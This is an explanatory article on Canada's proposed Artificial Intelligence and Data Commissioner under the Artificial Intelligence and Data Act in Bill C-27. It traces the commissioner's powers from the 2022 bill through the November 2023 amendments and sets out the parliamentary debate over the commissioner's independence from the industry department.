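# Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner

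## The commissioner in the 2022 bill and in the government's plan for enforcement

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner was a regulator that the Canadian government proposed in June 2022 to help enforce a new law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Canada never created the office. AIDA was part of Bill C-27, a larger bill on privacy and data. According to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, which records the bill's progress, Bill C-27 was still before a House of Commons committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Any government bill that Parliament has not passed lapses when a session is prorogued, or formally ended.

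Two documents set out the original design. The bill dealt with the commissioner in two sentences. In a much longer paper from March 2023, the government explained how it meant to enforce the act, going well beyond the bill in places.

The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry tabled Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. It contained three proposed acts and a short final part on when they would take effect (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022, *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*). The Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have replaced the main federal privacy law for businesses. The Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have set up a tribunal to hear appeals and impose penalties under the first act. Both came from an earlier bill that died when Parliament was dissolved in August 2021. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), was new. *Regulating AI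 in Canada* (Scassa, 2023) notes that the government had held no public consultation on AIDA and that it surprised many people.

AIDA covered private companies that built AI systems, supplied them or ran them in international or interprovincial trade. It excluded federal government institutions, as well as products and services under the control of the defence minister or the intelligence agencies. Its main duties applied to "high-impact" systems. A company had to assess whether its system was high-impact. If it was, the company had to reduce the risks of harm and bias, check that its measures worked, publish a plain description of the system and notify the Minister of any material harm.

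Bill C-27 used three of the ways Canada can set up a federal regulator. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, who would have enforced the privacy act, is an agent of Parliament, an officer who reports to Parliament and not to a minister. Philippe Dufresne took up that post in the same month for a seven-year term, and the privacy act would have required a yearly report to each house. The Governor in Council, which is the federal cabinet acting formally, would have appointed members of the new tribunal for up to five years and could have removed them early only for cause. The AI commissioner would instead have been an official inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, whom the Minister chose and who worked for the Minister.

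### Section 33

Section 33 of the Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022) was the entire legal basis for the post. It provided that the Minister "may designate a senior official of the department over which the Minister presides" as commissioner, to help the Minister administer and enforce Part 1 of AIDA, the part that regulated companies. It also allowed the Minister to delegate to the commissioner any of the Minister's powers, duties or functions under Part 1, except the power to make regulations.

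Both sentences use the word "may", so the Minister did not have to designate a commissioner or delegate anything to one. The act would have worked just as well in law with the post empty, because every power in it already belonged to the Minister. Section 33 would have allowed a commissioner with every enforcement power in Part 1 or one who only wrote briefing notes. It gave the commissioner no fixed term or protection from removal, set no qualifications, and required no report to Parliament or the public.

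Under section 31 of the bill, cabinet could name any federal minister to run Part 1, with the Minister of Industry as the default. Since the commissioner had to come from that minister's department, a cabinet order could have moved the whole arrangement out of ISED without any change to the act.

ISED's *Bill C-27 summary* was more definite, listing among the bill's effects the establishment of a commissioner who would support the Minister by monitoring companies' compliance, ordering third-party audits and sharing information with other regulators. A commissioner could have done all of this, but only with powers delegated by the Minister.

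The exception for regulations matters because AIDA left so much of its content to them. The Minister would have set rules for what records companies had to keep and how they published descriptions of their systems, gave notice of harm and carried out orders to publish information. Cabinet had the larger share. It would have decided which systems counted as high-impact, what risk measures companies had to take, what made harm "material" and who was qualified to audit. A commissioner could not have written any of these rules. Most of the act's duties applied only to high-impact systems, so they would have had no effect until cabinet defined the term.

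### The orders that the Minister could have delegated

Sections 13 to 20 describe what the Minister, or a commissioner with delegated powers, could have done if, for example, a company sold software that ranks job applicants and the regulations classed such software as high-impact.

The Minister could have ordered the company to hand over its general records at any time, without suspecting wrongdoing. Those records had to describe the company's risk measures and its reasons for classifying the system as it did. To get more detailed records, the Minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the system could cause harm or "biased output", roughly, unjustified adverse treatment on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as sex or race.

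If the Minister had reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken its duties or ignored an order for records, the Minister could have required it to audit itself or hire an independent auditor. The company would have had to pay for the audit in either case and give the Minister the report. The Minister could then have ordered the company to take specific measures to address anything in the report.

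Under section 17, the Minister could have ordered a company to stop using or supplying a high-impact system, without a prior audit, if the Minister had reasonable grounds to believe that the system created a serious risk of imminent harm. The Minister could also have required the company to publish information about its compliance, but not confidential business information. The Minister could have made any of these orders enforceable as an order of the Federal Court by filing a certified copy there.

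These powers were real but limited. The Minister could order corrective measures only against a company that had already been audited, and neither the Minister nor the commissioner could conduct the audit. The 2022 text also gave them no right to enter premises or test a system. So the regulator would have learned about the hiring software mainly from the company's records and from a report by the company or an auditor it paid.

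The enforcement powers were also weak on bias. The Minister could demand detailed records over "harm or biased output" but could stop a system only over harm, which the act limited to a person's physical or psychological injuries, damage to their belongings and their economic losses. Bias alone would therefore not have justified a stop order against software that marked down women applicants. The Minister would have had to show that the rejected applicants faced imminent economic loss or psychological harm, or else go through an audit and rely on a corrective order, whose scope might have been too narrow.

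Part 1 also gave the Minister powers to share and publish information, and the Minister could have delegated these too. The Minister could have passed information to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the Canadian Human Rights Commission, the Commissioner of Competition or the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken or was likely to break a law that the recipient enforced. The Minister could also have published details of a company's breaches and, where essential to prevent imminent harm, information about a dangerous system without its owner's consent. In November 2023 the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) proposed amendments that would have given several of the Part 1 powers directly to the commissioner.

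### Penalties and prosecutions

AIDA separated penalties that a regulator could impose from offences that a court would try. The first kind, called administrative monetary penalties, are sums that a company must pay after an administrative finding, without a criminal charge. Under section 29, these penalties were meant to promote compliance and not to punish, but the section set no amounts. Cabinet was to decide by regulation which breaches would carry a penalty, how large it could be, how a company could appeal and who would run the scheme.

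The government was much more specific in the same bill's privacy act, which capped administrative penalties at $10 million or 3% of an organisation's gross global revenue, whichever was higher, and had the tribunal impose them. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-27* (2022), a statement on how the bill fitted with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, contrasted this cap with AIDA, for which the department could say only that the future rules would have to meet Charter standards. A commissioner might have had no power to penalise anyone on the day AIDA took effect.

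The bill, by contrast, defined the offences in full. Under section 30, a company committed an offence if it broke any of the duties in sections 6 to 12, or if it obstructed or misled the Minister, someone acting for the Minister, or an independent auditor. It had a defence if it could show due diligence. Part 2 of the act added more serious offences that applied to anyone. Section 38 made it an offence to possess or use personal information for an AI system while knowing or believing that the information came from a crime. Section 39 covered making a system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless as to whether it was, if the harm then happened. It also covered making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss, if the loss followed.

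The maximum punishments depended on whether prosecutors proceeded by indictment, the route for more serious cases, or by the simpler summary procedure.

| Offence and procedure | Maximum for an organisation | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of sections 6 to 12, or obstruction: indictment | The greater of $10 million and 3% of gross global revenues | A fine at the court's discretion |
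| Breach of sections 6 to 12, or obstruction: summary | The greater of $5 million and 2% of gross global revenues | A fine of $50,000 |
| Offences in sections 38 and 39: indictment | The greater of $25 million and 5% of gross global revenues | A fine at the court's discretion, prison for five years less a day, or both |
| Offences in sections 38 and 39: summary | The greater of $20 million and 4% of gross global revenues | A fine of $100,000, prison for two years less a day, or both |

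The table omits disobeying an order from the Minister because section 30 did not make it an offence in itself, though some refusals might have counted as obstruction. Otherwise, the way to enforce an order was to file it in the Federal Court or wait for regulations that set a penalty for the breach.

The commissioner would have had little to do with prosecutions. The role covered only Part 1, which did not include the offences in sections 38 and 39. For breaches of the regulatory duties, the government said the Minister could refer a case to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada, which alone would decide whether to prosecute. If delegated the Minister's powers, the commissioner could at most have referred a case.

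### The Companion Document

The government set out that position in *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* (the Companion Document). ISED released it on 13 March 2023, according to *Canadian government releases companion document to proposed AI law* (Thompson, 2023). Six weeks later, the House of Commons approved Bill C-27 at second reading and sent it to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU). ISED wrote that it wanted to reassure Canadians who worried about AI, as well as researchers and firms who worried about regulation.

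In *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, the lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) called ISED's companion document an "information and marketing document" that did not answer the fundamental criticisms of AIDA, including that the bill was a shell. His complaint has some merit with regard to the commissioner, because while some of ISED's assurances rested on clauses in the bill, others rested only on the government's intentions.

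ISED described the commissioner as the head of an office that would become a centre of expertise in AI regulation. It argued that Canada needed one because many sensitive uses of AI fell under no existing regulator, and because people treated unfairly by a biased system might never find out. Besides enforcing the act, the commissioner would support and coordinate other regulators and study the systemic effects of AI. ISED added that writing the role into law would separate it from the department's other activities.

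That separation is hard to find in section 33. The bill created a title for an official but did not mention an office, budget or staff. Nothing in it prevented the Minister from giving the title to someone who also ran a programme to promote the AI industry. The coordinating role had only a weak basis in the Minister's power to share information about suspected breaches of other laws, and the 2022 text gave nobody the task of studying systemic effects. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), which merges the bill with its later amendments, shows that a clause on arrangements between the commissioner and other regulators did not appear until November 2023.

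ISED planned for the regulations to take effect two years after the bill became law, following six months of consultation, twelve months of drafting, three months of consultation on the drafts (a later passage in the same document gives 60 days) and a further three-month wait. It concluded that AIDA would apply no sooner than 2025. The first years would focus on education, guidelines and voluntary compliance. The commissioner would initially provide only education and assistance, and would add enforcement once companies had had time to adjust. Administrative penalties would be introduced only after the system had matured.

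The bill allowed this schedule but did not require it. Under section 41, cabinet could bring the act into force on any day or days it chose, so it could have waited two years or two weeks, and AIDA contained no duty to consult. It also provided no grace period, so once the relevant sections applied, the Minister could have issued orders and prosecutors could have brought charges. Section 33 was loose enough to suit the plan in one respect, since a Minister who wanted the commissioner's role to grow could have delegated the power to educate and issue guidance first and the power to order audits some years later.

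The promise to use outside experts had better support in the bill. ISED named three ways to bring them in, and each had its own section. The Minister could designate any individual as an analyst to help with enforcement, and the analyst would have to keep companies' information confidential. Independent auditors could examine companies. An advisory committee could advise the Minister, who could publish its advice. All three were optional, and the Minister could have let a company audit itself instead of using an independent auditor.

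ISED also told smaller firms that the commissioner would take their size and capacity into account, and that they would not be expected to have the same governance structures as large companies. The 2022 bill did not require the commissioner to do this. Austin and colleagues' comparison shows that this requirement, too, entered the bill only with the November 2023 amendments.

The government explained why it wanted to keep the commissioner inside the department. AI regulation was a new field that would change quickly, ISED wrote, so enforcement decisions would have important consequences for policy. The people enforcing the act and those making policy would therefore have to work closely together in the early years, under the Minister's direction. This is understandable, since an official who learns from an audit that a definition does not work can directly tell the people who draft the regulations.

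Still, the argument supports close contact between enforcement and policy more than it supports control by a minister, and critics objected that this minister was also responsible for promoting the AI industry. Scassa sees the choice as part of the government's wish for "agile" regulation, along with its heavy reliance on rules that cabinet could change without returning to Parliament. Scassa thinks agility has more to do with regulators who can respond flexibly and learn from data, and a regulator outside the department could presumably do that too.

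ISED's reasoning also applied to "the early years of the framework", which implies that the arrangement might later change. Bill C-27 required a parliamentary committee to review the new privacy act every five years. AIDA had no review clause, so the commissioner would have stayed under the Minister until Parliament passed another law.

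## The November 2023 amendments and the powers they gave the commissioner

In November 2023 the government drafted amendments that would have strengthened the commissioner's role. The commissioner would still have worked inside ISED, but the act itself would have given the commissioner the power to investigate companies, which the 2022 bill gave to the Minister. The Minister would have kept the power to make a company change or withdraw a system. The amendments were proposed to the INDU committee but never became part of the bill.

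### How the committee got the text

The Minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced the changes on 26 September 2023, when he opened the hearings on the bill at the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU). The transcript, *Evidence, Number 086* (2023), shows that he listed three amendments on privacy and five on AIDA, one of which would "strengthen and clarify" the commissioner's role. He did not provide the wording, and said the committee would get it at clause-by-clause study, when members vote on each provision. The witnesses would have finished testifying by then, on a text that the government meant to replace.

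Opposition members objected, and two days later the Conservative MP Brad Vis moved that INDU order the Minister to produce the drafts. Government members wanted the order to read "when they are available", but the opposition won a deadline of five business days by six votes to five, according to the committee's *Evidence, Number 087* (2023). The argument took up the whole meeting, and Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne, who had come to testify, gave only his opening statement. Liberal member Francis Drouin pointed out that ministers cannot move amendments in committee. A committee member would therefore have had to move any amendments Champagne sent, and a majority would have had to adopt them.

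On 3 October the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent an outline in place of the legal text. It listed the classes of AI system that the government wanted to treat as high-impact but had only a few lines on the commissioner's role. The government wanted people to have more confidence that the commissioner could act independently, and wanted the commissioner to coordinate the regulators that deal with AI. At the committee's 17 October meeting (*Evidence, Number 089*, 2023), the Conservative MP Rick Perkins complained that the minister had promised an amendment on the commissioner in September and now said only that the government "would support" some. INDU asked for the privacy texts first and agreed to wait for the rest until it reached AIDA. The full AIDA text arrived on 28 November, with a guide to the reasons for it.

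### The government's reasons and the wider scope of the act

In that guide, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) acknowledged that many people thought the bill gave the Minister too many powers and the commissioner no clear role. Some also saw a conflict of interest between enforcing AIDA and the department's work on economic development. ISED responded by writing into the act the role it had described in the Companion Document. The commissioner would carry out "key statutory functions independently", while the Minister would keep the power to order a company to act. ISED did not explain why the Minister should keep that power.

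The amendments also settled which systems the commissioner would deal with. Instead of leaving the definition of high-impact systems to cabinet, the new text put seven classes of use in a schedule to the act:

- decisions about employment, such as recruitment, pay and dismissal
- decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, at what cost and in what order
- biometric identification without consent, and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind
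- moderating and ranking content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the parties before them
- helping police and other peace officers to do their work

A system would have been high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within a class. Cabinet could have added, changed or removed classes after weighing factors such as the severity of possible harm and whether another law already dealt with it. The commissioner would have had no formal part in that decision. ISED wrote in its guide that complying would take little effort for a low-risk use within a class, but the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that the guide had no legal effect.

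The amendments added separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. A company would have had to assess and reduce the risks of these systems before release and have a qualified third party check that it had complied. The commissioner could therefore have investigated the makers of chatbots as well as companies with a product in one of the seven classes.

### Demands for information

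Section 13 would have required every company that supplied or ran a high-impact or general-purpose system to keep a new document called an accountability framework. It had to cover who was responsible for what, how the company managed risk and data, what training its staff received, and how staff were to report serious harm. The commissioner could have ordered a company to hand over its framework at any time, even without suspecting a breach. The commissioner could then have given guidance or recommended corrections, but could not have ordered the company to make them.

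Section 14 concerned disputes about whether AIDA covered a system. The commissioner could have ordered a company to provide its assessment of whether its system was general-purpose or high-impact and, if high-impact, in which class. The same applied to a company that supplied a machine learning model for use in someone else's high-impact system. The commissioner would then have had to tell the company in writing whether the assessment was right, and why.

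This reply would have been useful to companies, since the classes were broad and a wrong guess could lead to prosecution. But it would not have been binding, and the section did not provide for an appeal. A company could have kept treating its system as exempt, but it would have known that the commissioner disagreed and could order an audit.

### Audits

The largest new power, in section 15, let the commissioner audit a company. Under the 2022 bill, the Minister could make a company audit itself or hire an auditor, but nobody in government could do the audit. The amendments transferred those two powers to the commissioner. All three kinds of audit required reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken or was likely to break one of its duties under the act, a regulation, or certain orders.

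During any of these audits, the commissioner could have entered any place except a home, searched its computers, copied data and taken things away to examine. The commissioner could also have tested the AI system itself and ordered the company to supply specified information, including personal information and trade secrets. Section 15 did not require a warrant. It treated remote access to a company's computers as entry, but if the place was not open to the public, the commissioner could have connected only with the knowledge of the owner or person in charge.

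A company would have paid for an audit if it audited itself or hired an auditor. The text set no charge for an audit by the commissioner, so ISED would presumably have paid for it. The commissioner could have delegated the work to ISED employees, and the amendments did not provide for any other staff.

Under section 15.1, the Minister could ask the commissioner to conduct an audit. If the commissioner found reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, the commissioner had to conduct the audit, and otherwise had to refuse and give the Minister written reasons.

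The commissioner would have had some independence, because a minister who disliked a company, or who wanted to look tough after a bad news story, could not have sent in auditors without evidence. When the grounds for an audit existed but the minister had not requested one, the bill said the commissioner "may" audit the company, which left room to decide that another case was more urgent or that a self-audit would do. But if the minister made a well-founded request, the commissioner would have had to go ahead, personally or through ISED staff. A minister who sent enough of these requests could have set much of the commissioner's agenda.

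The amendments gave the Minister no power to block or end an audit. They also did not require anyone to publish the Minister's requests or the commissioner's refusals, so the public might never have learned of a disagreement between the two.

### Reports of serious harm and work with other regulators

Under sections 8.2 and 11, a company running a general-purpose or high-impact system would have had to investigate if it had reason to suspect that the system had caused serious harm, or that its safeguards against a risk of serious harm were not working. If the suspicion proved right, the company would have had to shut the system down until it had better safeguards and send the commissioner a report. It would not have needed permission to restart the system, but would have had to notify the commissioner when it did. ISED said the duty included near misses, where a company avoided serious harm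 only by luck or because someone outside the company stepped in.

The 2022 bill required companies to tell the Minister about "material" harm. The motions' threshold of "serious" harm is presumably higher, so the commissioner might have received fewer reports than the Minister would have. The motions did not define serious harm, though ISED gave death and bodily harm as examples.

Sections 26 and 26.1 covered the exchange of information between the commissioner and other regulators. The amendments expanded the 2022 bill's list of bodies that could receive information, adding three federal financial agencies, the ministers of health and transport, and provincial financial regulators. They also lowered the test for sharing, so that the commissioner would have needed only grounds to believe that the information might be relevant to the recipient's work, rather than having to suspect a breach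 of a law that the recipient enforced. For personal information or trade secrets, the commissioner would also have had to be satisfied that the recipient would keep them confidential.

Section 26.1 allowed eight of the federal bodies to send relevant information to the commissioner, even if another federal law would have prohibited it. This could have been important, because someone harmed by an AI system may well complain to a human rights or privacy regulator first. AIDA had no complaints procedure in either version.

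Under section 33.1, the commissioner could have made arrangements with nine federal bodies to help them with AI systems in their own fields. For example, the commissioner might have lent technical staff to the transport department. These arrangements were voluntary on both sides, and the other regulators did not have to consult the commissioner before making their own rules on AI. ISED hoped the commissioner would become a "central hub", but the text provided only the legal means for cooperation.

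Section 35.1 would have required the commissioner to publish a report online before 1 July each year on how the office had administered and enforced Part 1 of the act in the previous calendar year. The section did not require the Minister to approve the report or anyone to present it to Parliament, and it did not specify any statistics or cases that the report had to include.

### What the Minister kept

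Under section 16, the Minister could have ordered an audited company to comply with the act or correct a breach. The amendments added a power to make such a company withdraw or stop running its system if the Minister was satisfied that compliance was impossible in the circumstances. Section 17 kept the Minister's emergency power to stop a system without an audit and extended it to general-purpose systems. The Minister also kept the powers to publish details of companies' breaches and to make companies publish information about their compliance.

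Section 32 also left public education and general guidelines with the Minister, although ISED had said in the Companion Document that the commissioner would begin with education and assistance. The commissioner could have advised a company on its accountability framework but would have needed the Minister to delegate the power to issue guidelines for a whole industry.

The *Gowling WLG Primer on AI Regulation in Canada* (Guilmain, Wagner and Antaki, 2024), a law firm's guide to the amended text, lists the power to delegate among those that the Minister retained. Any minister could therefore have narrowed the default split between investigating and ordering by letting the commissioner issue stop orders as well.

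The Minister also kept control over the post itself. Designating a commissioner was still optional, as the comparison by Austin and colleagues shows. Under the new section 33(4), the Minister would exercise the commissioner's powers if the commissioner was absent or incapacitated, or if the Minister had not designated one. The section set no time limit, so a minister could have left the post empty for years and held every investigative power in the meantime. Section 15.1 would then have offered no protection, because the Minister would have decided whether there were grounds for an audit.

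The motions gave the commissioner no fixed term, no protection from dismissal and no separate budget. They also did not create a separate office within ISED, although the department's guide again described the commissioner's centre of expertise as "structurally separated" from its other activities. A commissioner who refused an audit under section 15.1 would have been refusing the minister, who had chosen them for the job and could apparently remove them from it.

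The drafters also seem to have missed section 30, where the offence of obstruction covered only the Minister, people acting for the Minister and independent auditors. None of the motions added the commissioner. A company that lied to the commissioner during an audit could have argued that the commissioner was using their own powers, not acting for the Minister.

### A hiring tool under the two designs

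Suppose a company sells employers in several provinces software that ranks job applicants, and the software seems to rank women lower than equally qualified men. The table shows who would have made each decision, assuming the Minister had filled the post and had not delegated any powers.

| Decision | 2022 bill | November 2023 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Does the act treat hiring tools as high-impact? | Cabinet, by regulation | Parliament, in the schedule, which cabinet could change |
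| Should the company hand over information? | Minister | Commissioner |
| Are there grounds for an audit? | Minister | Commissioner |
| Who does the audit? | The company or an auditor it hires | The commissioner, the company or an auditor it hires |
| Must the company correct the tool? | Minister | Minister |
| Must the company withdraw a tool that it cannot bring into compliance? | No express power | Minister |
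| Must the company stop at once because of imminent harm? | Minister | Minister |

Under the 2022 bill, the Minister's powers over hiring tools would have depended on whether cabinet's regulations covered them. If cabinet had left them out, the Minister could have learned little more than why the company considered its software exempt. If cabinet had included them, the Minister could have demanded detailed records on suspicion of bias, but could have ordered an audit only with grounds to believe that the company had broken a duty, for instance by failing to monitor its safeguards against bias. After the audit the Minister could have ordered corrections, but bias alone would still not have justified an order to stop the software at once.

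The 2023 schedule listed recruitment and hiring, so the software would have been high-impact from the start. The commissioner could have asked straight away for the company's accountability framework and its assessment of the software. Getting the company's test results might have been harder than before, because the amendments removed the power to demand detailed records on suspicion of bias. The commissioner would have needed an audit, which required grounds to believe that the company had broken a duty or was likely to. A biased ranking was not in itself a breach, because a company could assess and reduce the risk of bias, as the act required, and still sell a flawed product. The commissioner might have found grounds in a framework with no policy on bias, or in information from the Canadian Human Rights Commission.

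Once the audit began, the commissioner would have had much stronger powers than the 2022 bill gave the Minister. The commissioner could have copied the company's data and tested the software directly, perhaps by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's sex. The employers that used the software would also have had duties under section 11, and the commissioner could have audited them with sufficient grounds.

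The case would then have passed to the Minister. If the audit showed a breach, the Minister could have ordered the company to fix the software or, if that was impossible, to withdraw it, without having to prove imminent harm. This would have closed a gap in the 2022 bill. But the Minister would not have had to act on the commissioner's findings, meet a deadline or give reasons for doing nothing. The amendments did not require the commissioner to send the Minister the audit report, though that would probably have happened anyway, since both would have been in the same department. If the Minister did not act, the company could have kept selling the software. The commissioner could still have passed the evidence to the Canadian Human Rights Commission and mentioned the case in the annual report, within the limits of confidentiality.

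## The dispute over independence from the industry department

Most outside critics of the proposed commissioner thought the post should not be in ISED, for several reasons. ISED promoted the industry it would police. The Minister could choose and dismiss the commissioner, and could also decline to enforce the act. Some critics doubted that the department had the expertise, or feared that AI companies would have too much influence over it. A change that met one of these objections might not have met the others.

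### Promoting and policing the AI industry

Scassa objected in 2023, before the amendments, that both the Minister and the commissioner would work in the department responsible for innovation and economic development. The plan to combine oversight with promoting innovation predated AIDA. Scassa traces the post to December 2019, when the prime minister's office told the industry minister that a new data commissioner would oversee rules for large digital companies. The 2021 federal budget then funded a commissioner to help protect personal data and encourage innovation.

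*Planned Obsolescence* (Liauw and Krishnamurthy, 2023) compared AIDA with advice on regulators from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD recommends keeping a regulator at arm's length from government and not giving it conflicting goals, especially where the government has a stake. ISED's mandate included attracting investment and raising Canada's share of world trade. The government had also put money into AI companies. Ana Brandusescu, who researches AI governance at McGill University, reminded INDU in December 2023 of Element AI, a Canadian company that received heavy public and private investment before the American firm ServiceNow bought it.

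Liauw and Krishnamurthy, who worked at a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, also wanted Canada to follow the European Union's proposed AI Act. This comparison is less convincing because, by their account, the proposal required each member state to establish or designate a national authority, which does not obviously rule out a ministry. Bill C-27 itself was a better example. It left privacy enforcement to a commissioner who reports to Parliament, and they saw no reason to treat AI differently.

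Trade unions made the same objection at INDU's meeting of 31 October 2023, after the Minister had promised to strengthen the commissioner's role but before anyone outside government had the wording. The NDP member Heather McPherson asked the Canadian Labour Congress whether the commissioner should be an officer of Parliament, like the Parliamentary Budget Officer. Siobhán Vipond, the congress's executive vice-president, replied that people whose job was to promote AI could not reasonably be expected to provide checks on it as well. She wanted the office "housed separately" but did not choose a model, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #93 for Industry, Science and Technology*.

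Section 33 did not require the commissioner to promote AI. The conflict between promoting and regulating AI was more serious for the Minister, who would have kept the power to order corrections and withdrawals even after the November amendments. The Minister could have announced a grant to an AI company and, months later, decided whether it had to withdraw its main product.

An economic department can house a credible regulator. The Competition Bureau is part of ISED, and few people see it as an arm of industrial policy. But cabinet appoints its head, the Commissioner of Competition, who gets enforcement powers directly from the Competition Act, without delegation by the Minister. Under the 2022 bill, the AI commissioner would have had neither a cabinet appointment nor powers of their own, and the amendments would have added only some such powers.

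### Choosing and dismissing the commissioner

Scassa also pointed out that the commissioner would have no security of tenure. Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher, went further at INDU's meeting 111 in early 2024, saying the commissioner was not an independent actor because the Minister would appoint the commissioner, who would serve at the Minister's discretion.

The text supports this by omission, since section 33 set no term or grounds for removal and the amendments added neither. A commissioner who lost the title would not necessarily have lost their job, because they would have been a public servant with the usual protections. But a minister could have moved a troublesome commissioner to other work, which might have made the next one more cautious.

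Some business lawyers agreed with the critics. On 9 November 2023, before the amendments arrived, the NDP's Brian Masse asked a panel of lawyers about a commissioner independent of the Minister, like the Auditor General. David Young answered that Parliament should appoint the commissioner, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #96 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Alexander Jarvie, a partner at Davies Ward Phillips & Vineberg, called some independence from the ministry "imperative" and said a parliamentary officer sounded like a good way to achieve it.

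On 7 February 2024, the Conservative member Brad Vis asked large technology companies, which had by then seen the amendments, about the commissioner's independence. He worried that a commissioner who reported to the Minister would be caught between promoting economic development and protecting citizens. Rachel Curran of Meta told INDU that reporting to Parliament was "a great idea", but she objected to the commissioner's new power to audit companies and access their user data remotely, which she called unprecedented in liberal democracies.

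Curran had said earlier in the meeting that the commissioner could take this data without any concern for privacy. Curran exaggerated, because the commissioner needed reasonable grounds before auditing anyone. Still, a company facing such searches would obviously not want a politician to control them. At meeting 110, Vis again asked about reporting to Parliament and, according to openparliament.ca, stressed how much AI would affect every Canadian.

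### Control over enforcement

A minister could interfere by directing the regulator to pursue a particular company or by protecting one from enforcement. The November amendments addressed the first problem much more than the second, because they let the commissioner decide whether to audit a company but left any orders that followed to the Minister.

Tessono's testimony did not fully reflect this change. It described audits as at the Minister's discretion, which was true of the 2022 bill but not of the amended text. Tessono acknowledged the commissioner's new investigative powers but called them "far from enough", and argued that the commissioner should also be able to audit companies without first suspecting a breach, receive complaints from the public, impose penalties and propose regulations. Ashley Casovan, of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, had also told INDU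 in December that she wanted routine audits, like the yearly audits of company accounts.

Balsillie, Clement and colleagues (2024) made the harshest criticism of the amendments on 1 March 2024, in *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*. The group consisted of three organisations, including the digital rights group OpenMedia, and six individuals, including Tessono. They wanted Parliament to remove AIDA from Bill C-27 and start again with a public consultation, but offered draft amendments in case INDU went ahead. They accepted that the government had strengthened some of the commissioner's powers but thought it had completely failed to address the lack of independence. They predicted that the public would have almost no confidence in a commissioner who reported to the Minister.

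The group also reported that the Assembly of First Nations, a national organisation, objected to the lack of an independent commissioner, the exemption for defence and intelligence agencies, and the risk that AI would worsen racial profiling. Its more basic complaint was that Canada had not consulted First Nations on a nation-to-nation basis about a law that affected their right to control their own data. Moving the commissioner out of ISED would not have resolved that complaint. Even Balsillie and colleagues' draft, which required cabinet to consult party leaders about the appointment, did not require it to consult First Nations.

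Governments can also withhold enforcement by not finishing the rules. Scassa gives the example of Canada's anti-spam law, which Parliament passed in 2010 and which gave people a right to sue. Twelve years later, that right was still not in force because the government had not drafted the regulations. AIDA carried the same risk. The amendments reduced it by listing high-impact uses in the act, but cabinet would still have had to bring the act into force and create the system of penalties. An independent commissioner could have complained about a delay but could not have ended it. Even Balsillie and colleagues left the regulations on penalties to cabinet.

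### Expertise and the influence of industry

More fundamentally, Vis doubted whether the federal government knew enough to regulate AI at all. In December 2023 he recalled a review of the human resources department, which he said was still using methods from the 1970s. Casovan, who had worked in government, agreed that old technology caused problems there. She had also led the first version of the federal directive on automated decision-making, so the government had some relevant experience, although her team was at the Treasury Board Secretariat, not ISED.

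Independence would have done little to fix a shortage of expertise, because a separate office would have had to compete for the same specialists as ISED. It might have had more trouble recruiting them at first, without an established department behind it.

Amazon and Google preferred to rely on regulators that already knew their industries. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services had no strong view on whether the commissioner should report to Parliament. She was concerned that no single person or organisation could understand the risks of AI in both banking and medicine, so she wanted Health Canada and the financial regulator to handle their own fields. Jeanette Patell of Google agreed and pointed to the United Kingdom's use of existing regulators.

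Bianca Wylie, a partner at the consultancy Digital Public and a much fiercer critic of the industry, reached a similar conclusion. When a committee member asked her in December whether Canada should copy the Privacy Commissioner's independence, Wylie did not want an AI commissioner at all. She argued that a system's harm depends on where people use it, so the ministers responsible for cars or forestry should deal with AI in those fields. She also doubted that many people had time to complain to a specialist commissioner.

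Casovan made the best case against dividing the work among regulators. An AI system in health care may raise questions of consumer protection as well as patient safety, and she wanted one point of accountability for such cases. The amendments partly addressed this by letting the commissioner help other regulators, but those regulators could have refused.

On 7 December 2023, nine days after the amendments arrived, Brandusescu told INDU that the arrangement was prone to regulatory capture because ISED would both promote and regulate AI. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. She compared ISED to nuclear agencies that have had the same two jobs, and argued that such an agency would inevitably favour commercial interests.

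"Inevitably" is too strong, and Brandusescu did not give an example of ISED going easy on a company. But there was some evidence about whom the department listened to. The Minister had given INDU a list of about 300 consultations held after he tabled the bill, and one member counted 216 that were mostly with big business and 28 with academics. Ryan Turnbull, the Minister's parliamentary secretary, defended the consultations, saying they had included universities, privacy experts and consumer groups. He also said the bill had started with recommendations from the Minister's AI advisory committee, which he described as a group of industry experts.

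This makes the worry about industry capture reasonable, but it does not show how ISED would have enforced the act. An independent office can be captured too, since its staff may depend on companies for technical knowledge and later for jobs. Brandusescu did not think a new commissioner would solve the problem. She wanted several departments to redraft the law outside ISED, and she opposed giving all the power to one agency, even the Privacy Commissioner.

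### The government's case

ISED's main argument, made in the Companion Document, was that enforcement and policy had to stay close together in the early years. The Minister, François-Philippe Champagne, gave this argument some support before INDU in September 2023, although he was defending AIDA's flexible design rather than the commissioner's place in the department. ChatGPT had appeared only months after he tabled the bill, and he thought Parliament might get to update such laws only once a decade. If regulations have to keep up with AI between those updates, close contact between the people who write them and the people who inspect companies becomes more valuable.

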